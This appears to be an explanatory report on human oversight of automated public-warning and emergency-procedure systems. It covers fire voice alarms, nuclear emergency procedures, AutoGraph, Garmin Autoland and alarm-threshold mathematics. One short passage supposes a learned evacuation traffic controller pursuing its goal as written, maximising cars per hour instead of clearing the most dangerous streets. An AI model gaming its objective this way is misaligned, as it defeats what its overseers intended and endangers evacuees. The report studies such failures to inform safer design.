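# Human oversight of automated emergency systems that instruct the public

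## What these systems do and where people stand in them

Automated emergency systems that instruct the public detect a hazard and tell the people it threatens what to do, with machinery carrying out some or all of the steps in between. Examples include the fire alarm in an office tower and the networks that send flood, wildfire and tsunami messages to mobile phones. Human oversight is whatever allows a person to check, approve, change or stop what the machinery does. Much of the research on oversight concerns conventional automation, and its findings apply to artificial intelligence (AI) only by inference.

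### From a smoke detector to a spoken instruction

The City of Bellevue's *Emergency voice/alarm communication systems* sets the rules for alarms in high-rises in Bellevue, Washington. It is a 2020 amendment to the International Building Code, a model code that American states and cities adopt and adapt. When an automatic fire detector trips, water starts to flow through the sprinklers, or someone pulls a manual alarm box, the system must sound a tone and then play voice instructions without further human action.

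The City of Bellevue's *Requirements for Emergency Voice Alarm Communication Systems* (2016) contains a script for emergency announcements. A tone sounds for 3 to 10 seconds, then a recorded female voice asks for attention three times. A male voice then announces an emergency and says, "While this report is being verified please proceed to the nearest exit". Buildings of more than ten storeys generally have to evacuate in phases, and people in them are told to take the nearest stairwell down four floors and go back inside.

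The Code of Massachusetts Regulations contains the same sentence on automatic voice instructions, and guidance from California's Department of General Services (DGS) differs mainly in allowing a live voice as well as a recorded one. In a high-rise, the message must reach at least the floor where the alarm started and the floors directly above and below it. The City of Orange Beach's *High-Rise Emergency Voice/Alarm Communication (EVAC) Systems* (2024) gives the example of a twenty-storey building where a fire on the fifth floor may send the message to floors four, five and six.

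Nine steps lead from the hazard to the end of the emergency, and the same nine recur in much larger systems.

| Step | What it settles | In the Bellevue high-rise |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Has something happened that needs attention? | A detector, the sprinkler flow or a person at a manual box |
| Judge | Is the hazard real, and whom does it threaten? | The system treats the signal as a fire; people verify it afterwards |
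| Choose a procedure | Which prepared response fits? | The building's evacuation plan, full or phased |
| Authorise | May this message go out now? | Nobody at the time |
| Write | What will the message say? | A recording of the city's wording |
| Send | Who receives it, and how? | Loudspeakers, on at least three floors |
| Observe the response | Are people following it, and is it helping? | Whoever is on the scene |
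| Revise | Does the instruction still fit? | A person speaks live over the recording |
| End | When does the instruction stop applying? | A person; the city's script has no recorded ending |

The recording tells people to leave before anyone has verified the report, and they are already on the stairs while someone checks it. The city requires the voice to give "approved information" in line with the building's evacuation plan, so the people who approved the plan authorised the instruction long in advance for every future fire. When the recording plays, nobody has yet decided whether that particular signal warrants emptying three floors.

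This report distinguishes alarms, warnings and instructions, although in ordinary speech "fire alarm" covers the detector, the noise and the voice together. An *alarm* is a signal to operators or equipment that a measured value or a detected event needs attention. In a fire alarm system, it is the signal from the detector to the control panel. A *warning* is a message telling the public that a hazard threatens them. An *instruction* is the part of the warning that says what to do, such as evacuate, shelter or stay put. Each can be wrong while the others are right. For example, the Bellevue recording is the same wherever the fire is, so if the smoke is in the nearest stairwell, the alarm and the warning are correct but the instruction sends people into the smoke.

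An *emergency procedure* is a written sequence of checks and actions for a defined kind of emergency. Its *entry condition* is the state that must hold before a person or system starts it. In Bellevue, a single tripped detector meets that condition. A *false alert* warns people of a hazard they don't face. A *missed or late alert* is one that never goes out or arrives too late to act on. An *all-clear* tells people that the danger has passed and the instruction no longer applies.

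### Who decides that the message goes out

Systems handle the authorising step in one of three basic ways. Under *human approval*, the system sends nothing until a person agrees. Under *human veto*, it sends the warning unless a person stops it in time. Under *automatic issue*, the warning goes out with no human decision about that event, as in the Bellevue high-rise and with earthquake warnings that must go out within seconds to be useful. Engineers often call the first two "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

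Approval and veto can look almost identical on an operator's screen, but the designer's choice between them determines which error can occur when the operator doesn't respond. The operator may be away from the desk, busy with another call or unsure. If the system requires approval, no warning goes out, and a real hazard leads to a missed or late alert. A system that gives the operator only a veto sends the warning unless the operator stops it, so the public receives a false alert if the detector was wrong.

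Neither requiring a person's approval nor giving a person a veto guarantees that anyone checks the system's decisions. According to SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by a group of European science academies for the European Commission, a person who approves decisions keeps real authority only if they can understand and question the machine's advice, and a person with a veto has to notice when to use it. The review found no research yet on how much human control is adequate for different tasks in a crisis. Such research exists for weapons, automated vehicles and medicine, so anyone who sets the level of control for a public warning system today is reasoning largely by analogy.

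The live microphone in Bellevue does not fit any of the three arrangements, since the person comes in after the message has started. The City of Bellevue requires live speech to override the recording, and the recording to resume once the speaker lets go of the microphone. A fire officer who tells the twelfth floor to stay put has thus corrected the instruction only for as long as the officer keeps talking, unless someone also silences the recording. (Some buildings instead give staff a short time to investigate before the message plays, which is closer to a veto.)

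### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for how people and computers share control comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who set out a ten-level scale in 1978 while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help and the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a set of options, then a shorter list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the human afterwards. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human. Approval and veto are adjacent on this scale, which perhaps explains why people confuse them.

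A single level of automation for a whole system hides the differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. The nine steps above fit these functions fairly well. Detecting and observing are acquisition, judging is analysis, choosing, authorising, revising and ending are decisions, and writing and sending are execution.

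Suppose a county faces a wildfire. Software scans camera images for smoke around the clock, and a model simulates where the fire will spread. An emergency manager looks at the simulation, telephones the fire chief, and picks the zones to evacuate. A language model drafts the message, and the manager corrects a road name. The notification platform then delivers it to every phone in those zones without further human action. Detection and delivery are almost entirely automated, while the decision to evacuate is hardly automated at all. The county would satisfy a rule that "a human must be in the loop" even if nobody checked the smoke-detection software or whether the message reached the right phones.

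Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for choosing what to automate. They wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effect on people's workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. This reflects their observation that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it, and can add new demands for coordination. For example, a manager who no longer drafts messages now has to proofread them, which may not be easier.

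Specialists now doubt how much the model can predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. SAPEA adds that the classic levels assume one operator in a stable setting, whereas a crisis involves many people and machines, and more autonomy can worsen their overall performance if it weakens their shared picture of events. The levels are still useful for describing who does what, but they are a poor basis for forecasting how a control room will cope in an emergency.

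### Rules, detectors, controllers and agents

Two systems can sit at the same level and still go wrong in quite different ways, depending on what does the work.

The oldest kind of system follows fixed rules, such as playing a certain recording when a certain detector trips. SAPEA does not count such systems as AI unless they also learn or reason. Their great strength is that the same input gives the same output, and anyone can read the rule beforehand. They fail when events differ from what the rule's writer had in mind, and they repeat the error every time the same case arises.

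A statistical detector uses what it learned from past data to estimate whether a pattern, such as a grey smudge on a hillside camera, indicates a hazard. It will always miss some real events and flag some harmless ones, and changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. According to SAPEA, such models do best on hazards that recur often in similar settings. They do worse on rare events, and when the climate or human activity has changed the patterns they learned from. A flood model that works in one river basin may fail in the next. There has been progress on these problems, notably in forecasting rare tropical cyclones. The models can also be overconfident just when they are wrong, so a high confidence figure is least informative in unfamiliar cases, where supervisors most need it.

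A learned controller goes further and selects actions, having learned which ones score well against a goal. A hypothetical example is a controller that sets the traffic signals along an evacuation route. It can fail by pursuing the goal as written, such as maximizing the number of cars per hour, when the people who set it wanted to clear the most dangerous streets first. Its actions also change the conditions it learned from. SAPEA raises both concerns about AI in crises generally, and applying them to learned controllers is an inference rather than a finding from the field.

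Language-model agents are programs built around a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate more of it. They can also use tools, for example to look up a map, query a database or perhaps send a message. Their characteristic error is a fluent but false statement. A rule that misfires tends to produce something visibly odd, like an evacuation message in an empty building, whereas a shelter address invented by an agent looks exactly like a correct one and can be caught only by checking it. SAPEA also reports that training on human feedback can narrow the range of what these models produce, which is a drawback when the unusual scenario is the one that matters. The evidence for both points comes from general research on language models, because studies of their use in crises were still sparse in late 2025, and the reviewers classed agents that support crisis decisions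 as experimental.

### How far AI has come into emergency management

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), counts 1,179 products from 717 companies in the American market. Jensen and colleagues chose these from 1,892 candidates, which they found by searching the web, company databases and conference exhibitor lists between October 2025 and March 2026. Response to emergencies accounts for 53 percent of the products, recovery for 36 and preparedness for 12. These shares divide the market only roughly, since about a fifth of the products serve two of the areas. More than 40 percent of the products are general-purpose software not designed specifically for emergencies.

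Where AI is used in the chain matters more here than how many products use it. Jensen and colleagues found it concentrated in detecting triggers, modelling hazards, drafting and translating messages, and working out routes and traffic. Delivering alerts, issuing orders and moving people were still mostly done by rules-based systems or by people, roughly as in the imaginary county above. AI is therefore most likely to affect a public instruction indirectly at present, through the forecast a manager reads or the draft a manager approves.

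Jensen and colleagues' total depends partly on how AI is defined, because they include rule-based expert systems and SAPEA mostly does not. They worked almost entirely from public information, much of it the companies' own, and used language models to find products, which favours firms with a strong online presence. Most importantly, they counted products for sale and did not observe which ones particular offices use or how well any of them perform. *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, a student's narrative review of 27 sources by Shams, is much weaker evidence, but it identifies the same gap, since most of the work it covers is conceptual or simulated, with little validation in real emergencies.

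Jensen and colleagues take their adoption figures from a 2025 study of emergency management offices by Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Of the eight technologies in that study, AI was the least accessible to offices at every level of government. Among rural, suburban, county and small-population offices, 39 percent said they had no access to it. Offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000, and only 3 percent of state offices made AI available to local or tribal ones. RAND judges that most state and local offices are still in the earliest stages of adoption, closer to hearing about the products than to running them. Argonne's figures were more than a year old when RAND used them, and access may well have risen since.

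## How a machine carries out an emergency procedure

A system that acts without a human decision needs a substitute for it, often a written procedure. Nuclear power plants have some of the most carefully developed procedures. These guide control-room crews rather than the public, but a plan for evacuating a valley has much the same parts, and a machine will probably go wrong in the same ways when following either. This is an inference, because the evidence here comes from reactors, simulators and one aircraft.

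### Checks, responses and transfers

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a plant's protection systems start automatically when important measurements pass set limits. The operators then use the emergency procedures, first to check that the automatic systems worked, then to diagnose the situation by a fixed logic and to act until the plant reaches a lasting safe state or experts can step in.

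The Westinghouse Owners Group (1982), an association of companies with Westinghouse reactors, sent the American regulator preliminary procedures in a two-column layout that is still in use. Volian's *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (2024), a template hosted by a supplier of procedure software, uses this layout, for example. The template's entry conditions include any lit alarm for a trip, which is a rapid shutdown of the reactor.

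One procedure from the owners' group covers a reactor that is still producing nuclear power when it should have stopped. The left column of its first step gives the action and the expected response. The crew verifies that the reactor has tripped, or shut down, by four signs: lights showing that the control rods have reached the bottom, open breakers, rod positions at zero, and a falling neutron count. If those signs are missing, the crew follows the right column, headed "response not obtained", and trips the reactor by hand. If it still won't trip, they go to a different procedure.

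The expected response to a step in an emergency procedure is not always a good sign. In the procedure for an overheating core, the expected response at step 6 is a temperature below 1,200°F (about 650°C), but at step 9 it is a temperature above 700°F, because a crew that reaches step 9 probably still has a hot core. If a programmer showed every expected response in green, operators at step 9 would see a reassuring colour when the core was still hot.

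A crew can leave a procedure in two ways. "Go to" sends them to another procedure without bringing them back. "Return to guideline in effect" sends them back to what they were doing before, much as a subroutine returns control to the main program. For example, the second step of the procedure for unwanted nuclear power is to check whether the reactor is still sustaining a chain reaction. If it isn't, the crew returns, so someone who started the procedure by mistake leaves it after two steps. A machine can do the same if its programmers made it record which procedure it left and where.

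### Diagnosing the event or responding to symptoms

An event-based procedure starts from a diagnosis. For example, the crew concludes that a particular pipe has broken and opens the procedure for that break. If the diagnosis is wrong, they may carry out every step correctly but be following the wrong procedure. Kim and Park (2014), in *Development of Emergency Operating Guidelines for a Research Reactor*, note that emergency procedures received much more attention after the accident at Three Mile Island.

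A symptom-based procedure starts from the state of the plant, so the crew needs to establish that the core is too hot, but not why. The Westinghouse Owners Group grouped its symptoms under six safety functions: keeping the nuclear reaction stopped, cooling the core, having somewhere for the heat to go, protecting the reactor coolant system from damage, protecting the containment building, and keeping enough coolant in the system. Each function has a status tree, a short series of questions about instrument readings. Every branch ends in "satisfied" or the number of a procedure. EDF Energy describes a similar "State Oriented Approach" for the British version of its EPR reactor. The approach covers emergency operation for all the accidents in the safety case, but not severe accident management.

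Emergencies at nuclear plants still require some diagnosis. The Volian template is partly meant to help assess conditions and find the right recovery procedure. Examination notes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2011) treat assessing the plant and selecting a procedure as work for a senior reactor operator.

Machines can act on symptoms more easily than on diagnoses, because software can test whether a temperature is above 1,200°F, while someone has to work out that a pipe has broken. The same is true of public warnings; the Bellevue fire alarm responds to a tripped detector without identifying what is burning. Relying on symptoms also makes a system more dependent on its instruments. An operator with a mistaken diagnosis may notice that the readings don't fit it, but a machine that acts on the readings alone has nothing to compare them with.

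### A loss of cooling as a state machine

In a pressurised-water reactor, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, which are large boilers. The core overheats if too little water reaches it. The Westinghouse Owners Group's procedure for this has about thirty steps, and its central part can be written as a state machine, a list of states with a rule for moving from each to the next. The version below leaves out several checks, including those of the containment building, the hydrogen level and the reserve water tanks. The procedure starts when the core-exit temperature, which is the temperature of the coolant as it leaves the core, reads above 1,200°F.

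| State | Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inject water | Are the emergency pumps running? | Go to 2 | Start them, then go to 2 |
| 2. Fill the boilers | Is there enough water in the steam generators? | Go to 3 | Keep backup water at full flow, go to 3 |
| 3. Test for severe overheating | Is the core exit below 1,200°F? | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
| 4. Test whether the procedure still applies | Is the reactor's water level low and the core exit above 700°F? | Go to 5 | Leave for the loss-of-coolant procedure |
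| 5. Cool through the boilers | Does releasing steam bring the boiler pressure down? | Go to 6 | Go to 7 |
| 6. Wait | Is the core exit below 400°F and the core covered with water? | Leave for the loss-of-coolant procedure | Stay in 6 |
| 7. Last resorts | Is the core exit below 1,200°F? | Keep trying to lower boiler pressure | Start the coolant pumps, then open the relief valves, then every other vent |

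Suppose the core exit temperature is 1,250°F. The machine starts the pumps, fills the boilers, detects at state 3 that the temperature is too high, and skips to state 5. Releasing steam works, so the machine waits in state 6 until the core is cool and covered, then exits the procedure.

Suppose that just after the machine enters the procedure, the temperature signal sticks at 650°F. (Real plants have many such thermometers, so this assumes that the machine uses only one or that the fault affects them all.) At state 3 the reading is below 1,200°F, so the machine goes to state 4. There the reading is below 700°F, so the machine switches to the ordinary loss-of-coolant procedure without having released any steam. The core is still at 1,250°F. The log shows that every check was answered correctly for the reading, and the condition that would bring the machine back depends on the same faulty signal.

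If the signal sticks at 1,300°F instead, the machine operates correctly until state 6, then stays there indefinitely even though the reactor is cold. The outcome is worse if the steam release has failed, because the one bad reading then sends the machine to state 7, where it opens the relief valves and vents and lets coolant out of the reactor.

Several of the procedure's limits include allowances for measurement error, and one step that the table omits requires at least two temperature readings below 400°F before the crew continues. The allowances cover small gauge errors but not a stuck gauge. Requiring two readings helps if the instruments fail independently.

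Regulators consider faulty measurements ordinary enough to test operators on them. In an NRC simulator examination for operators at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, a temperature indication falsely reads high, and the control rods move in response. A failed level transmitter on a tank then cuts off cooling water to part of the plant. In both cases, the candidates have to notice and correct a wrong action the plant took because of a bad measurement.

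### From pages on a screen to automatic steps

IEEE 1786, a guide from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, distinguishes three types of computerised procedure. A Type 1 system displays the text, and the operator reads the instruments and works the controls. A Type 2 system also takes in plant data and evaluates the conditions in each step. A Type 3 system can also carry out steps. It usually runs a series of them on the operator's command, then stops at a hold point until it gets permission to continue.

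When the thermometer is stuck, the operator of a Type 1 system at state 3 looks at the temperature display, and quite possibly at the instruments next to it. The operator of a Type 2 system sees "650°F" and a tick. The tick gives them less reason to look at the other instruments, though they still can. A Type 3 system may have left the procedure before anyone looked.

Much therefore depends on where designers put the hold points. Good places are before a step that nobody can undo, such as opening the relief valves, and before a transfer to another procedure, since a wrong transfer changes every later action. A hold point is a form of human approval, but if it expires after a set time and the machine carries on, it becomes a human veto, and the designer should describe it as one.

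For refineries and chemical plants, the International Society of Automation's ISA-106 committee uses a comparable division into manual, computer-assisted and fully automated procedures. It also divides each automated task into issuing a command, performing it and verifying the result. Verification matters most in an emergency, when equipment may be damaged. A program that orders a valve to close and records it as closed without checking has omitted the confirmation that the "expected response" column is meant to provide.

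### AutoGraph and NuHF-Claw

Procedures that people can follow easily are often hard to automate. For example, an instruction to "normalize" a system may involve several operations on several screens, and an experienced operator knows which ones. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor plant.

The main part of AutoGraph is a map of the control-room screens, and the system is not a language model. The researchers recorded where operators clicked and used these records to build, by hand, a graph of the buttons and readings, with each one's name, position on the screen and menu. Given a line of a procedure, the software finds the matching item in the graph, works out the route through the menus and clicks through to it on the same screens a person would use.

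The test took place on a full-scope simulator, with six graduate students in nuclear science and no licensed operators. They worked through five scenarios with 29 steps in total, and every step was a look-up, such as checking whether a certain pressure was 13.86 megapascals. AutoGraph was significantly faster than the students in every scenario (p < 0.001). The result is believable, but it only concerns finding numbers in menus. The test involved no valves, branches, faulty sensors or emergency, although a prize for the fastest student added some time pressure. The researchers had also mapped only selected panels.

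One result is a reason for caution about the paper's risk estimates. The six students made two errors on the same look-up, although the human-reliability method that the researchers attached to AutoGraph put the chance of an error there at 0.82 percent. Six people are too few to refute that estimate, but two errors would be surprising if it were right.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also uses language models. A neural network reads 33 plant measurements and names the event that has occurred, and AutoGraph finds the screen path for the matching procedure. A simulated operator, running code written by a language model, then estimates how long a person would need. Another component built on a language model estimates how likely a person is to make a mistake. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. If the risk is low, the software may help the operator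 navigate the screens, but if it is high, the software can only suggest an action, which the operator must approve.

The researchers also tried this on a simulator, using procedures for shutting the reactor down. The paper first mentions three graduate students and later six participants. It reports about three hours of data from sessions of 20 to 40 minutes each, which three people could not have produced. The results include workload estimates for three operator roles, but no count of how often the gate stopped a bad suggestion or held up a good one, so they don't show whether the gate works.

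The risk component of that design can take up to 150 seconds, which may be acceptable during a planned shutdown but is far too slow for an earthquake warning. The gate also requires human approval when the software predicts that the operator is overloaded, which is when a person is least able to consider the suggestion properly.

NuHF-Claw also makes event diagnosis the first step again. According to the AutoGraph paper, the group's earlier diagnostic network identified the initial fault correctly every time, but its data came from seven simulated scenarios. A classifier of this kind can ordinarily choose only among the events it has learned, so it would label an eighth event as one of those seven, and the system would retrieve the procedure for the wrong event.

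A learned controller may have no written steps. An operator then can't check which step it is on, and any hold point has to be outside the controller. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose such an outside check in *GURU*, a company's paper about its own product. In their design, learned models suggest actions, fixed rules can refuse them, and a validated physical model makes the final decision. They argue that a model's confidence in its own answer can't replace this check, since models can be confidently wrong.

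That argument is sound, but the paper's strongest results come from aerodynamic simulation and tracking objects in orbit. Several of the mechanisms are still research goals for reactor control. An outside check also depends on its data. If the rules and the physical model use readings from the stuck thermometer, they won't catch the mistake.

### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, has carried out a whole procedure outside a simulator. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot doesn't touch the controls for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. It then picks an airport, flies there, announces itself by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

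On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane there. The fullest account is AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), which draws on statements from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

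The pilots were conscious throughout and decided to leave the system on. The operator said they did so because of cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the all-or-nothing design of the emergency systems. The pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can switch it off at any point, so they had what this report calls a veto.

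Aviation authorities have said much less about the pilots' decision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told CBS News that the aircraft had landed safely after the pilot lost communication with air traffic control, that an emergency autoland system had been activated, and that it was investigating. The account of what the pilots did and why therefore comes from the operator, which had an obvious interest in showing that its crew acted well.

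Autoland flew correctly, but it repeatedly and wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" to the tower and on the emergency frequency. Another pilot heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say that they had lost cabin pressure, but heard nothing more after a couple of calls. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* repeated the machine's message as fact, and the site later published a correction. According to AOPA, the American pilots' association, fire officials reported that nobody needed medical treatment.

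Autoland has several entry conditions, and only some of them suggest that the pilot is unable to fly. In this case, it wrongly used the announcement for an incapacitated pilot. The operator described the design as all-or-nothing, so the pilots seem to have had no way to correct the announcement while keeping the automatic landing. The mistake did little harm, since an emergency landing needs a clear runway whoever is flying. A similar mistake would matter more in a message to the public, because a wrong reason can lead people to take the wrong precautions.

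Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that this was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency in October 2026, although more than 2,500 aircraft had the system by then. One success is encouraging but can't establish a failure rate. None of these accounts mentions a learned model, so the case is evidence about automation generally rather than about AI.

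### Which failures a person can detect

An NRC examination task shows how a crew can end up in the wrong procedure without any broken equipment. Half an hour after a shutdown, the crew is working through a loss-of-coolant procedure, and the computer that normally displays the safety functions is out of service. The candidate has to evaluate the status trees by hand from a table of readings, and should find that the procedure for unwanted nuclear power now takes priority. A mistake in the trees would lead to a less urgent procedure. People can detect this error if they check the plant's state separately from the procedure in progress. An operator who only confirms that each step went as written may never find it, because every step of a wrong procedure can succeed.

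Two emergency procedures can require conflicting steps. If the reactor won't stop and its pressure is too high, the Westinghouse Owners Group's procedure has the crew open the pressuriser's relief valves so that pumps can force in boron, which slows the nuclear reaction. The group's procedure for an overheating core has the crew close the same valves before releasing steam. A machine that ran both procedures at once would open and close the valves in turn. Ranking the procedures by urgency prevents this if the ranking covers both. A person can see such a conflict as it happens, but reviewers are far more likely to find it by checking the procedures beforehand. Software can help them by listing every command to each valve.

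Unforeseen combinations of faults are harder to handle. IAEA's *Development and Review of Plant Specific Emergency Operating Procedures* (2006) treats these procedures as essential even in accidents beyond those that a plant's designers planned for, and symptom-based steps make that more realistic. But the Catawba examination, with its sticking valve, bad sensors and loss of feedwater, contains only combinations that somebody thought of. The overheating procedure requires the crew to consult the plant's technical support centre if the hydrogen level is too high. A person can usually tell when the steps aren't working, but deciding what to do instead takes expertise and time. A machine will request help only under conditions its programmers specified.

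A person or machine following a procedure sometimes cannot detect **bad sensor data**. A second source that doesn't share the fault can help, such as another thermometer, a camera or someone at the scene. The two pilots over Colorado knew at once that the announcement of their incapacitation was false. The controller in the tower had little information besides the announcement, and most people who receive an automated warning are in the same position.

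## From alarm to the decision to warn

An alarm is often the first sign of an emergency. A person then decides whether it justifies warning the public, or someone has already decided by writing a rule into the software. Either way, the decision depends on the probability that the alarm is right, which is often much lower than people expect.

### Setting the threshold

Alarm systems exist because a large plant has more measurements than people can monitor, as the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) points out. The simplest alarm compares one measurement with a limit. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper about language-model agents that run a simulated chemical plant, describes the usual form, in which a high alarm starts when the measurement reaches a limit L and clears only when it falls below L − h. The margin h, known as hysteresis, stops the alarm from repeatedly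 switching on and off when the measurement hovers near the limit. With a limit of 4.0 metres and a margin of 0.2 metres, waves that move a river gauge's reading between 3.9 and 4.1 metres cause one alarm rather than dozens. Designers can also require the reading to stay high for, say, thirty seconds, which prevents alarms from brief spikes but delays every real alarm by thirty seconds.

As conditions in the simulated plant get worse, the agents first receive an alarm, then an automatic safety interlock operates, and finally the plant stops. The alarm doesn't determine how the agents should respond, and acknowledging it changes nothing in the plant.

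Lowering the river gauge's limit to 3.5 metres would detect more floods, and detect them earlier, but it would also cause alarms for high water that goes down harmlessly. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, describes this trade-off with two rates, both of which rise when the limit is lowered. The hit rate is the share of real events that the system detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of uneventful occasions on which it gives an alarm.

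Stephenson gives the example of a hazard, such as freezing days, that occurs once in thirty days on average. With a false alarm rate of 8 percent, the forecasts predict just under half of the freezing days. Lowering the threshold raises that share to about three-quarters, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 23 percent, or almost seven false alarms a month instead of two or three. Predicting more freezing days with fewer false alarms requires a better detector.

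### The base rate

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Suppose an event is present in 1 of 100,000 checks. The detector catches 99 percent of events and gives a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 checks when there is no event. The table shows the expected results of ten million checks.

| | Event present | No event | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
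| Number of checks | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| One detector gives an alarm | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent detectors both give an alarm | about 98 | about 10 | about 91% |

One detector produces 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so an alarm is right about 1 percent of the time. If the detector checks once an hour, there will be an event about every eleven years and almost nine false alarms every year. If the system issued warnings automatically, each false alarm would become a false alert, like the false earthquake alert of December 2025.

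This detector has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent by Stephenson's definition, yet 99 percent of its alarms are false. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses "false alarm rate" for the second figure, the share of warnings that no event follows. A buyer therefore needs to know which of the two figures a supplier is quoting.

Requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms. Both give a false alarm in the same check once in a million checks (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or about ten times in ten million. They both catch a real event 98 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.99). An alarm from both is therefore right in 98 of 108 cases, or about 91 percent. However, the system now misses two events in a hundred instead of one.

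That calculation assumes that the detectors fail independently. If one in a hundred of their false alarms instead has a cause that affects both, such as a surge in a shared power supply, the share of joint alarms that are right falls from 91 to about 47 percent. If one in ten has a shared cause, the share falls to about 9 percent. If they all do, it falls to 1 percent, the same as with one detector.

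Shared faults are also hard to find by testing. In the milder case, the shared fault occurs once in 100,000 checks, so engineers who check hourly would wait about eleven years to see one. They can learn more by tracing what the detectors have in common, such as power, software, location and, for learned detectors, training data. The stuck thermometer in the reactor example is a shared fault if every check uses the same signal. A person who confirms an alarm from the same reading doesn't count as a second detector.

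The base rate also changes from day to day. Suppose the event is a wildfire, which is 100 times as likely on hot, windy days and is then present in 1 of 1,000 checks. On those days, a single alarm is right about half the time, although the detector is no better. A fixed rule for responding to alarms ignores this change, but a duty officer who has seen the weather probably won't.

### The cost-loss rule

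How sure should an alerting authority be before it warns people? Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of acting on a warning, and L the loss that acting prevents if the event happens. Without a warning, the expected loss is p × L. With a warning, people pay C whether or not the event happens. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which gives the rule:

warn when p > C/L

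Losses that would happen either way appear on both sides and cancel out.

Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's boy who cried wolf. Six villagers who leave work for an hour at $10 each lose $60, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10 percent likely. If he judges the odds well, up to 90 percent of his calls could still be false. (Stephenson regards a ratio of a tenth as typical for users of weather warnings.)

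Suppose that evacuating the valley below a dam costs $2 million and that doing so before the dam fails would prevent a loss of $1 billion. The ratio of cost to prevented loss is 0.002, so a 1 percent chance of failure is enough to justify evacuating. If the single detector described above monitors the dam every hour, false evacuations will cost about $18 million a year, and true ones will prevent losses averaging about $87 million a year. Financially this is worthwhile, but residents will have to leave their homes unnecessarily almost nine times a year.

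Consulting a second, independent detector works much better if there is time. If it also gives an alarm, the probability of failure rises to about 91 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000, well below the 0.002 needed to justify evacuating. The authority would then order almost no false evacuations, but it would miss about one more failure in every hundred.

Every automatic warning system has a cost-loss ratio built into its threshold, even if nobody calculated it. Roulston and Smith make this point about weather forecasters who issue yes-or-no warnings, and they recommend publishing probabilities so that users can apply their own ratios. Probabilities work for a farmer deciding whether to cover a crop, but an evacuation order has to be yes or no. An authority that uses an automatic system should therefore at least calculate the ratio its threshold implies and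 ask whether it would defend that ratio in public.

### What is hard to price

Injuries during an evacuation belong in C, but the planner then has to add them to lost wages and fuel. The planner can avoid this by counting only deaths. If evacuating a town would kill one person on average and staying would kill 500 if the hazard struck, the threshold is 1/500, or 0.2 percent. This avoids putting a price on a life, but it leaves out fairness, because the people most likely to die in the move may be frail patients who aren't the most at risk from the hazard.

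The losses from an unnecessary evacuation also fall on residents and businesses rather than on the official who decides whether to warn. But an official who fails to warn may face an inquiry. Officials may therefore warn too readily to avoid an inquiry, or wait too long to avoid angering businesses.

L also depends on time. If half the residents can no longer get out by the time a second reading arrives, the preventable loss has halved and the threshold has doubled. Waiting for better evidence can therefore make an evacuation harder to justify even as the hazard becomes more certain. Eventually, leaving may become more dangerous than staying, and the right instruction changes from evacuate to shelter.

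The effect of lost trust is probably the hardest to estimate. Roulston and Smith include it by assuming that only a fraction q of people comply with a warning, so the expected cost of issuing one is qC + (1 − q)pL. If q is constant, C/L is still the best threshold. If q falls as false warnings become more common, the best threshold is higher. In their simplest version, acting costs very little, every forecast probability is equally common, and the compliance rate equals the threshold. The best threshold is then about 58 percent instead of nearly zero. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60 percent threshold for early warnings of severe weather.

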